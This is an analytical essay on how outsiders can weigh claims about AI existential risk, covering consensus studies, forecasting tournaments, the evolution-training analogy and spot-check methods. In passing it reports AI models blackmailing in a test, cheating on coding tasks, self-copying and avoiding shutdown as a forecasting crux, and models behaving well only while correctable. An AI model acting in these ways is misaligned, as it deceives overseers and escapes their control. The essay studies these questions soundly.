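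In AI safety, how to count results also depends on the claim. A hundred failed attacks don't weaken the claim that a model can be made to misbehave, but they matter a great deal to the claim that most models resist such attacks.

### Rating papers by what they conclude

The most famous attempt to count opinions in a literature is *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013). It covers 11,944 abstracts published from 1991 to 2011 that mentioned "global warming" or "global climate change". Volunteers rated whether each abstract endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming, rejected it, expressed uncertainty or took no position. Two people rated each abstract without seeing the authors' names.

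Cook's team found that 66.4% of the abstracts took no position on human-caused warming, 32.6% endorsed it, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. The headline figure of 97% is the share of endorsements among the abstracts that took a position. The team also asked the papers' authors to rate their own work. Far more of these papers took a position when their authors judged the whole paper, and the share of endorsements among them was again 97%.

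David Legates and colleagues replied that only 41 abstracts, or 0.3% of the total, explicitly said that humans had caused most of the warming since 1950. The same abstracts can therefore yield 97%, 33% or 0.3%, depending on which claim one counts and which papers one includes in the total. But the 0.3% is a poor measure of opinion, because a scientist who studies how warming affects salmon has no reason to state in the abstract how much of the warming humans caused.

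The economist Richard Tol criticised the search terms and the quality of the ratings. The volunteer raters came from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, and their first ratings of endorsement disagreed a third of the time. Tol's correction for errors reduced the consensus to 91%. Cook's team answered that this figure would require about 300 abstracts rejecting human-caused warming, which nobody had been able to find. Tol had no doubt that the literature overwhelmingly supports the view that humans are changing the climate, so the dispute was mainly about the method.

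Like a survey, such a count measures agreement rather than truth, but Cook's team did at least record what the papers concluded. The counts of AI-safety papers, such as the 2,328 from three big conferences, record only the papers' topics, so they don't show a consensus for or against the extinction thesis.

Someone could repeat Cook's study for AI safety by rating whether each paper says that AI is likely to cause extinction, denies it or takes no position. Most papers would probably take no position, and the raters would have to find a way to include forum posts.

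### Two ways to summarise a field

Outsiders can also rely on summaries by people who have read much of the literature, but these summaries address different questions. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) is a systematic review, which means that the researchers fixed their search and selection rules so that others can check or repeat the process. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers that combined a term for AI, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as training or operation.

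The search ended in November 2023 and produced 2,666 papers. Following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. Papers were excluded if they weren't mainly about AI, didn't give safe AI as a motivation, or applied only to one narrow use. This left 383, about one in seven.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, which can make systems go wrong when their data contain errors or unusual cases. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour, such as systems tampering with their own rewards or resisting correction, and included the few papers that directly discuss existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is much broader than preventing extinction and has a lot in common with older safety engineering.

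That is true of the papers they collected, but their selection rules strongly influenced which papers those were. Searching for "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary research on reliable classifiers, including work on support vector machines and random forests, which are older statistical methods that don't appear in extinction scenarios. The databases also exclude forum posts, as the review acknowledges. The review should be useful to someone who wants to know what peer-reviewed safety researchers work on. It doesn't assess whether the arguments for existential risk are good, and its authors say their findings don't make those risks less important.

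The International AI Safety Report 2026 selects its evidence by expert judgement instead of a fixed search rule. It can therefore give one strong experiment more space than fifty weak ones, and use company reports and preprints that a search of journals would miss. But readers can't check what was left out. A sceptic might also suspect bias because the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, fears a catastrophe himself. However, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated the members of its advisory panel, so the report is harder to dismiss as the work of one camp.

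The report describes disagreement in words, without taking a vote or calculating a combined probability. On the risk that people lose control of AI, it describes experts ranging from those who find the idea implausible to those who think it likely or severe enough to need attention now. This is more honest for a minister than a single number, but it doesn't show which step the experts disagree about. Two experts could call loss of control unlikely for different reasons, one because she thinks advanced AI is a century away and the other because he thinks it will be easy to correct. If a company built advanced AI next year, only the first expert would have to change her mind.

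## Which arguments survive criticism by informed opponents?

Finding out exactly where experts on AI risk disagree requires getting them to argue with each other. An argument has survived criticism when well-informed opponents have attacked it, its defenders have replied, and a neutral reader can say what is still in dispute. It can survive without convincing its opponents, but not if no competent critic has attacked it, however popular it is.

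Arguments often survive criticism in a weaker form. Someone may claim that a bridge is certain to collapse and, after an engineer replies, still have a good case that nobody has inspected it for years. The weaker claim is worth knowing, but supporters may go on quoting the original one.

### A tournament for persuasion

The Forecasting Research Institute staged this kind of argument among 169 participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to a post that Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They forecast dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to persuade each other.

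In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts were also more worried than the superforecasters about nuclear war and pandemics, but the gap was much wider for AI.

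Four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if people had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they had looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, especially when nobody could soon prove them wrong. As support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

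The extreme forecasts are also consistent with an honest belief that the danger will come from systems that don't exist yet. Someone who believes this should give ordinary forecasts for 2025 and frightening ones for 2100. The mistake about other people's opinions is more telling, because it suggests that these participants were used to being around people who agreed with them.

### Who was right about the first few years?

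By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of them concerned AI's results on difficult tests. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| What AI systems did | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
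| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The superforecasters expected the Olympiad gold medal in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030.

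You can compare the two groups by the probability each gave to the four results. The experts' probabilities were two to four times as high as the other group's, and multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But multiplying assumes the results were independent, and they mostly reflected the same surprise, that language models improved faster than nearly everyone expected. A single ratio of two to four is probably nearer the truth. It supports the experts' view of how fast AI was improving, which is only one part of the case that AI could cause extinction.

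On green technology, the experts did worse than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So perhaps specialists tend to expect quick progress in their own field, and in AI they happened to be less wrong.

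The groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. These rules were harder to beat than they sound because many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.

The correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk was close to zero, so the results don't show whom to trust about 2100. With only 38 questions, the institute could easily have missed a modest relationship. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

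### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Some readers of the tournament's results thought the superforecasters hadn't understood the case for AI risk. Scott Alexander, for example, suspected that many participants had barely seen the arguments before, and that a couple of months split among a dozen other topics wasn't long enough to absorb them.

The institute therefore ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, a joint study in which people who disagree try to locate or settle their disagreement. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament and explained themselves well. The eleven worried participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Most of them were recommended by Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by effective altruists.

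The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays arguing for worry, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. The two camps then argued on a private forum and met by video every two weeks in pairs, with one person from each camp. In each call, both people had to summarise the other's view and look for a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main issue. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours, and the worried group spent a median of 31.

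The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below a million or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year. A future in which AI rules and billions of people live on without any power wouldn't count, although Carlsmith's definition would include it.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried group lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, so the group seems to have been influenced more by the news than by its opponents.

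Individual estimates varied widely around the medians. At the start, the most worried sceptic put the risk at 3%, and the least worried member of the other camp put it at 4%. The lowest estimate among the sceptics was one in a billion, thirty million times lower than the highest. Some sceptics think the risk is negligible, but another told the organisers that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

At the end, the participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and the worried group's list of sceptical arguments closely matched the sceptics' own. Each camp could also describe the other's reasons for worry or calm. The disagreement is therefore unlikely to come from simple ignorance, though some participants complained that the other camp had misunderstood them. A stricter test would have been to mix anonymous summaries from both camps and see whether people could tell which ones their opponents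 had written.

### What would change their minds?

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all due to resolve by 2030, and asked each person how likely the event was and what their answer to the main question would be if it happened. Before considering any of these events, the worried group's median answer to the main question was 25% and the sceptics' was 0.1%.

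| Event by 2030 | Worried: how likely? | Worried: risk if it happens | Sceptics: how likely? | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, get resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
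| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| The US economy grows by 4% a year or more | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The crux that would do most to bring the camps together was the one about AI copying itself, which is whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group will conclude that a leading model can do all three things "in the wild". If so, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. If not, the worried group would become slightly less worried, because years of progress would have passed without this danger appearing.

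Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Your present estimate of a risk $U$ has to equal the average of what you would think if the crux $C$ happened and what you would think if it didn't, weighted by how likely each is:

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

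Suppose a sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% thought there was a 20% chance of seeing something by 2030 that would raise it to 1%. Even if her estimate would otherwise drop to zero, it should already be 0.2% today. So someone with a very low estimate can't expect it to change much, although an unlikely finding could still raise it a lot. Percentage points also don't show the relative change. If METR did find these abilities, the worried group's estimate would be 25 times the sceptics' instead of 250 times.

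Of the questions that would be resolved before 2030, the most informative for each camp was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics wouldn't change their view at all if the alignment researchers became less worried. The worried group would give some weight to a change of mind among the superforecasters, but much less than to one among the alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly not blind loyalty, because if people whose reasoning you trust have changed their minds, they have probably seen something that would change yours. But an outsider still faces two camps that trust different people's judgement.

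Several favourite topics of public debate wouldn't change the median person's estimate in either camp: a boom in the American economy, AI writing successful apps and academic reviews, and the government requiring testing before release. Learning whether AI can solve new maths problems would also barely change the sceptics' estimates. It is therefore hard to use their poor forecast of the Olympiad against their view of extinction, because they hadn't based that view on the forecast.

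These answers are less reliable than they look in the table. One question was about two separate events in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people. When the worried participants had ten minutes to consider it, their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe if that happened was 37%. After about an hour, the median was 17%, which is lower than their starting estimate. Presumably some of them realised that disasters on that scale might frighten governments into acting. One participant still said 90% and another 6%.

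A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve as yes at any time, but as no only at the deadline. Until then, the absence of a finding from METR is weak evidence for the sceptics. One alarming incident is also not enough for a yes, because a model that breaks out of a test environment, for example, may still be unable to keep itself running or resist being shut down. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that one of the detailed criteria would be far harder than the others for the biggest models to meet, because they need specialised hardware. Anyone claiming that this crux has resolved should therefore check the published criteria first.

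### Agreement over a thousand years

The camps' forecasts were much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and more kinds of disaster. The median worried participant gave a 40% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable, and the median sceptic gave 30%. They also gave almost the same probability, 88% and 90%, that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100.

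But they disagreed by centuries about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many sceptics think that AI will be highly capable by the end of the century but that people will stay in charge for three or four hundred years after that. Some argued that AI would also need physical abilities to replace humans, and that a long tail of jobs would still require people.

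The two camps agreed more on the thousand-year question, but it changed both the period and the list of disasters, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from each. The answers therefore don't show that the camps agree about the danger and differ only about the date. The sceptics were also somewhat readier to accept lesser disasters this century. They gave a median of 1% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, ten times their figure for existential catastrophe, while the worried group gave 32%.

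Nobody has shown any skill at forecasting a thousand years ahead, so the 30% and 40% deserve little weight as estimates. They are more useful for showing what the sceptics believe. The sceptics had read the case for worry and rejected most of its timetable, but they hadn't concluded that AI is harmless.

### Why did so few people change their minds?

One possible reason is that the arguments are weak. A proof that AI will kill everyone, or that it can't, would surely have changed more minds in eight weeks. Neither camp seems to have an argument that compels intelligent, well-paid opponents to agree. But many good arguments don't do that, including most of those people use in court or in politics.

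The participants may have been stubborn, as Karger and colleagues suspect the tournament's participants were. But people rarely abandon their positions in such exercises, even when they have new data. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers such as that each theory had "evolved a bit". The AI forecasters had mainly discussion to go on, so it isn't surprising that their views moved only a little.

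The adversarial collaboration also had a selection effect, because its organisers deliberately picked people who disagreed strongly. The sceptics had still put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in a tournament with incentives for persuading them otherwise. Anyone the tournament had persuaded would not have qualified as a sceptic. The study is therefore weak evidence of how a typical well-informed person would respond to the same arguments.

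Different starting assumptions explain much of the remaining disagreement. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be very hard, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that humans would go extinct or that they would survive alongside smarter machines.

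People who disagree about the probability of catastrophe can give a new argument the same weight and still end up further apart. Suppose both camps agree that an argument for catastrophe deserves a likelihood ratio of 3. Someone at 0.1% should move to 0.3%, and someone at 25% should move to 50%. Both have reasoned correctly, and the gap between them has doubled. If they had already heard the argument, neither should move.

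Starting assumptions can still be criticised, however. The sceptics offered few detailed refutations of particular arguments for AI risk. They mainly objected to the type of argument, because they distrust long chains of theoretical reasoning about events with no precedent. Somebody could test whether that distrust is justified by collecting such chains from past debates about technology, without knowing how they turned out, and checking how often their conclusions came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* similarly suggests studying whether people who trust theoretical arguments are better or worse forecasters.

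Both cases survived criticism in a limited sense. Able sceptics spent 80 hours on the argument for catastrophe without finding a flaw that its defenders accepted, and the defenders couldn't talk the sceptics out of their reasons for doubt. The remaining disagreements are fairly clear and concern how soon AI will far exceed people, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond.

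### The evolution analogy

A study of whole positions can't show how well a single argument holds up to criticism. The comparison between evolution and AI training is a good argument to examine because Yudkowsky has used it for years, critics have challenged it in detail, and it bears directly on whether AI will develop dangerous goals.

Natural selection favoured whatever genes left the most copies of themselves, so in a loose sense it trained our ancestors for a single objective. But people don't care about copying their genes for its own sake. They enjoy ice cream, which didn't exist when our taste for sugar and fat evolved, and they use contraception. Both would have been hard to predict from the objective alone.

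Developers train a neural network by a method called gradient descent. The network contains billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and a formula called the loss measures how badly it performs on the training data. The algorithm works out how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the loss, and then adjusts all of them slightly in the direction that reduces it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

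Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Developers repeat this step a huge number of times.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI made this way will be like us in that what it ends up wanting will have no simple relation to what its makers trained it to do. They call a mature AI's preferences "practically impossible to predict" and think those preferences are extremely unlikely to match ours.

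### Genes, brains and parameters

Barnett and colleagues reply that gradient descent controls a network much more finely than natural selection controlled the human brain. Selection can change only genes. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit into 750 megabytes, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Most of what those connections store is learned during a person's life and isn't in the genome.

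They compare evolution to someone who designs a learning algorithm, releases it into the world and hopes for the best, so it isn't surprising if the result has odd preferences. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, so it is more like how a brain learns than how brains evolved. For example, they point out that someone raised in a culture where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very probably think so too.

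Quintin Pope made a similar argument in 2023. According to a summary posted with *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he thought that AI could form values much as humans do, with many general goals instead of a single fixed one, and that training data contain plenty of examples to learn from. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between invented characters, one character asks why anyone would declare the problem hopeless without studying the available details of how networks learn.

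The point about genes is strong because it is true, biologists on any side of the AI debate could confirm it, and it concerns a difference that matters to the conclusion. Anyone who still uses the analogy needs to explain why it holds despite that difference.

The best answer is that someone can control every parameter of a network without controlling what it will do in new situations. Training rewards behaviour regardless of the goal behind it. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that many different goals could lead an AI to play a friendly character in some situations, and that these goals would lead to very different behaviour elsewhere.

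A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose you want a formula that returns whatever number you give it, and you check it at 0, 1 and 2. Both of these pass perfectly:

$$f(x) = x \qquad\qquad g(x) = x + x(x-1)(x-2)$$

But at $x = 10$, the first gives 10 and the second gives 730. Even with complete control over every term in the formula, you could not have determined from your three checks which one you had.

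Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that real training uses far more than three examples and tends to favour simple patterns, so it is more likely to find $f$ than $g$. They note that millions of people use AI every day in situations that never came up in training, and the systems rarely do anything like plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that none of those situations gave an AI the power to take over, so they all fall within the range where the two formulas nearly agree.

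The example about lending money doesn't decide the matter either. Medieval merchants grew up in a culture that condemned interest, yet many of them charged it under another name. Their upbringing shaped their opinion of interest roughly as intended, but it shaped their behavior much less reliably. Children are also born with evolved drives such as hunger and affection, and nobody knows how much moral development depends on them.

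### Is the theory unfalsifiable?

Barnett and colleagues also object that no observation seems to count against the theory. They say Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee language models or how easy it would be to make capable ones behave in a friendly way, and have explained each development afterwards. They argue that nobody can test a theory in time if it makes predictions only about superhuman AI.

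*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a forum post that responds to the essay claim by claim, accepts this principle. Its author is also wary of high probabilities of doom because pessimists give very different arguments. But this disagreement doesn't make the author much more confident that AI is safe, since people in such a young field haven't yet agreed on how to think about the problem.

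A claim that nobody can test now may still be true, but it should bother an outsider when someone is nearly certain of it. Yudkowsky and Soares are open to that criticism, and someone who gives the same theory a 10% chance is much less so.

The charge also applies to the opposite theory. People who believe that today's training methods will produce friendly superhuman AI expect today's models to be friendly, and so do people who believe that the friendliness will disappear once AI has enough power. Ordinary good behaviour therefore barely favours either theory over the other (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Barnett and colleagues compare the pessimists to someone who suspects that a co-worker's home-made biscuits are poisoned. The two cases differ because we have long experience of co-workers, nearly all of them harmless, and nobody trained the co-worker to seem nice through millions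 of corrections.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite some bad behaviour by AI models as evidence for a theory of alien drives. Their examples include a Claude model that blackmailed someone in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human failings, so the examples fit a theory of human drives better.

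They have a point, but their alternative is also hard to test. Humans have done almost everything, from nursing strangers to committing genocide, so a theory that AI has human drives rules out very little. It isn't very reassuring either, because a person with ordinary selfish preferences and superhuman power could be extremely dangerous, and so could an AI that had learned the same preferences.

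The November 2025 argument that models rarely misbehave in serious ways is about the models of that time. An outsider should check it again whenever companies release more capable models or give models more freedom to act.

### One attempt or many?

Even if training often produces the wrong preferences, developers might notice and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail once AI is strong enough to kill everyone, because engineers can test their ideas only on weaker AI, and those ideas then have to work the first time on the stronger AI.

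Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between weak and strong AI systems. They give the example of Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle stage, in which it can sometimes resist control but people can still learn from their mistakes. They note that OpenAI's models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, found problems and fixed them.

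Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that slow progress would help. They say that if you were raising dragons as slaves, the adults would roast you whether they had grown up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so we know nothing about how their growth affects safety. This is a bit unfair to a thought experiment, but the story does assume the point in dispute, that the adults will all want to roast their owners despite everything people learned from the young ones.

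If AI became powerful gradually, developers would have more chances to notice problems. This would help less if an AI behaved well partway through because it knew that people could still correct it. Researchers can at least begin to study in existing systems whether a model would do that and whether anyone could detect it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, an AI company that aims to automate work. They open their essay by saying that critics accuse them of working to destroy the world, and they would lose a great deal if governments accepted the case for stopping. Yudkowsky and Soares have staked their reputations on the danger. These interests are a reason to check what each side's claims rest on, but they have no bearing on factual questions such as how much information a genome contains.

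The evolution analogy still works as a warning. In one real case, a process that selected for a single result produced minds that wanted other things, so nobody can assume that training an AI for good behaviour guarantees good motives. The analogy doesn't show that a mismatch is almost certain in AI, because evolution and training differ in a way that could make training much more predictable. The dispute has narrowed to how trained behaviour carries over to situations where an AI has far more power, and whether people would see a failure coming early enough to fix it. An outsider following the dispute should look for experiments on those two questions, since more analogies won't settle them.

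## What can an outsider check in twenty hours?

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study spent a median of 80 hours on AI risk. Few journalists or ministerial advisers can spare that much time, but many could find twenty hours for a question that matters to their work. Nobody can judge a whole field in twenty hours, but that is enough time to examine one claim and see how far you can trust its proponents on points of fact.

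| Hours | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 | Write the claim in one sentence, with your probability for it and what would change your mind |
| 2–5 | Read the strongest statement of the case for it |
| 6–9 | Read the strongest criticism, and any reply |
| 10–14 | Check 30 factual claims drawn at random, at ten minutes each |
| 15–18 | Trace the citations that the conclusion depends on |
| 19–20 | Write down your new probability and what would change it next |

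Nobody has tested this timetable against another, and a short paper will take less time to read than a book. The first hour is probably the most useful, though it is also the easiest to skip. "AI is dangerous" is too vague to check, so you need a claim that an opponent could say is false. You should also decide what would count against your view before you read the evidence, because afterwards it is tempting to explain away whatever doesn't fit.

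An outsider can find the strongest statement of a case by asking its supporters which one they would send to an intelligent doubter. To find the strongest criticism, the outsider can ask them which critic they find hardest to answer, since critics who choose their own target often pick a weak one.

### Spot checks

A spot check is a close look at a few of a work's claims to find out how far to trust the rest. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass, made the method popular on LessWrong as "epistemic spot checks". In *What comes after epistemic spot checks* (2019), she says she wants to know whether a non-fiction book is right before she memorises anything in it, but if she already knew which claims were true, she wouldn't need the book. So she checks a sample of the claims and assumes that the others are about as good.

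Two claims about Rome show how much the difficulty of checking varies. She confirmed with a single search that the emperor Valerian spent his last years as a prisoner of the Persians. The claim that nobody built bigger ships than the Romans until the fifteenth century looks just as easy to check. She and three other people searched for it and thought they had confirmed it, but the quick answer was misleading. Someone who looks only at European ships, for instance, can't rule out a bigger one in China. Searching for whatever would make a claim false is safer than searching for the claim itself.

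It is better to draw claims from the whole book, because authors often take special care over their opening and the disputed material may come much later. *Epistemic Spot Check*, an older description of the method on LessWrong, recommends taking them from the first few pages, which is more convenient.

Spot checks can also stop too early. Van Nostrand wanted to know whether she could rely on Examine.com, a website that reviews research on vitamins and supplements, so she asked Martin Bernstoff to check some of its reports. He had time to review only two, and not in depth. She published his reviews in *Review of Examine.com's vitamin write-ups*, with a warning about their limits and a request for more volunteers. Checking two reports is useful if they turn out to be full of mistakes, but it can't show that the rest of a large website is reliable.

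Some people have tried the method on AI safety. LessWrong's current list of spot checks includes a 2023 post by titotal, who also questioned Nate Soares's list of conditions for survival. In it, titotal argues that Eliezer Yudkowsky is wrong about "covalently bonded equivalents of biology". If titotal is right, readers should be more careful with Yudkowsky's chemistry, but they would still have to ask whether his case for extinction needs that chemistry or whether an AI could defeat humanity some other way.

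In a discussion of *How's that epistemic spot check project coming*, Van Nostrand argues that scoring works by their number of citations would become a worthless shortcut as soon as it was popular, because writers would add citations without changing anything else.

### Minimal-trust investigations

Holden Karnofsky uses a much slower method. In *Minimal-trust investigations* he describes suspending his trust in other people and studying a question until he can keep up with the experts on one narrow part of it. Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and later helped run Open Philanthropy. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he now works at Anthropic on preparations for highly advanced AI, so he has a stake in the AI debate, but his main example is about malaria.

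The usual case for insecticide-treated bed nets is that they cost only a few dollars each and rigorous trials show they save children's lives. Karnofsky read the main review of those trials and many of the original studies. The researchers had worked hard to make sure people used the nets, sometimes visiting homes daily or weekly, which today's charities don't do. The most recent randomised trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets that charities now distribute.

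So he had to find out whether people use the newer nets and whether mosquitoes have become resistant to the insecticide. GiveWell collected scattered survey data, asked charities for their records and sent people to watch nets being handed out. Some of the people he consulted said there was evidence beyond the trials, because malaria also falls wherever charities hand out nets. But in at least one case the malaria figures behind this claim were estimates from a model that assumed nets reduce malaria, so citing them as evidence for nets was circular.

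The case for nets held up fairly well, though with more doubt than before. Karnofsky says most such investigations leave him much less sure. He hadn't worked on the question for years when he wrote about it, so his account is a guide to the method rather than to malaria today.

A minimal-trust investigation takes far more than twenty hours, but an outsider can borrow two parts of it. The quicker part is checking attributions, which doesn't require a view on who is right about the subject. When someone criticises a person for saying something, Karnofsky sometimes finds the original and reads it thoroughly to see whether the critic has been fair. He has been surprised by how often people misrepresent each other, and by default he no longer trusts claims of the form "person A said X", even when they come with a quotation. He gives no figures for how often this happens, so it is only an impression.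 Four hours of the timetable would allow about eight such checks at half an hour each.

The other part is choosing whom to trust. Karnofsky studies a small piece of a subject closely, looks for people who reason well about that piece, and gives their opinions more weight on the rest. He looks for thoughtfulness and responsiveness rather than agreement with him. He admits this can go wrong, because a beginner may misunderstand the piece, and some real experts may never have studied it.

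### What does a clean sample show?

Suppose you check 30 randomly chosen claims and find no serious error. If a fraction $p$ of all the claims are wrong, the chance of drawing 30 good ones is $(1-p)^{30}$. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with your result, set that chance equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095$$

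If you check $n$ claims and find no errors, the error rate is probably below about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 30 claims, that limit is 10%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To lower the limit to 1%, you would need to check 300 claims without finding an error, which would take about 50 hours at ten minutes each.

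One serious error among the 30 raises the ceiling to about 15%. If you don't decide beforehand what counts as serious, you may excuse errors by writers you like. Citing a study that found the opposite of what the writer claims is a serious error, while a wrong date usually isn't.

The calculation also assumes that you notice every error. If you notice only half of them, 30 clean checks put the ceiling at about 20% instead of 10%. Four people checked Van Nostrand's claim about Roman ships, and none of them saw anything wrong with it at first.

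The most important condition is that the claims are randomly chosen. You can number the paragraphs of a book, have a computer pick 30 numbers, and check the first factual claim in each chosen paragraph. A sample picked another way can't support the bound. If 300 of a literature's 1,000 claims are false, an advocate who knows it well could easily hand you 30 true ones. The most famous claims are also a poor sample, because people may have checked them more thoroughly than the rest, or because they may have become famous by being surprising, which false claims often are.

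For a whole literature, it is quicker to draw ten papers at random and check three claims in each. But claims in the same paper tend to be good or bad together, which makes them less informative than 30 separate ones. If the correlation within a paper is 0.3, the formula for the effective number gives about 19 independent checks:

$$\frac{30}{1 + (3-1)\times 0.3} \approx 19$$

The ceiling then rises to roughly 16%.

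Even a literature with very few errors can reach a false conclusion. Suppose a report on a proposed dam makes 100 factual claims. Ninety-nine, about rainfall, costs and concrete, are true. The other, that the rock under the site is solid, is false, so the dam would collapse. A random sample of 30 claims would miss that error 70% of the time. The timetable therefore has separate hours for tracing key citations, which you choose deliberately, starting with those that support premises essential to the conclusion.

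### How good are quick judgements?

Ten minutes per claim is enough to look something up but seldom enough to find out whether an experiment was any good. Researchers have tested how well people can guess that by asking them to predict whether a published finding will replicate, meaning that it will appear again when someone repeats the study with new data.

Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. Participants who read only a short description were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for those who were also told how strong the original evidence was.

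The average hides a useful pattern, which the researchers describe in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social Science Studies Replicate*, a summary of an earlier version. Participants fairly clearly expected ten findings to replicate, and nine did. They clearly expected four to fail, and all four did. They were divided on the other 13, of which five replicated. So they were right about 13 of the 14 findings on which nearly everyone agreed, but their opinions were of very little use on the rest. An outsider can't get the same benefit from one strong hunch, because it took a crowd to show which findings people agreed on.

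The largest project of this kind is SCORE, which the American military research agency DARPA funded to find better ways of judging research. Its 865 researchers took claims from 3,900 social-science papers published between 2009 and 2018. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the results, which appeared in April 2026. Other teams tried to replicate 164 papers and succeeded with 49% of them by the usual standard. The effects they found were less than half as large as in the original studies.

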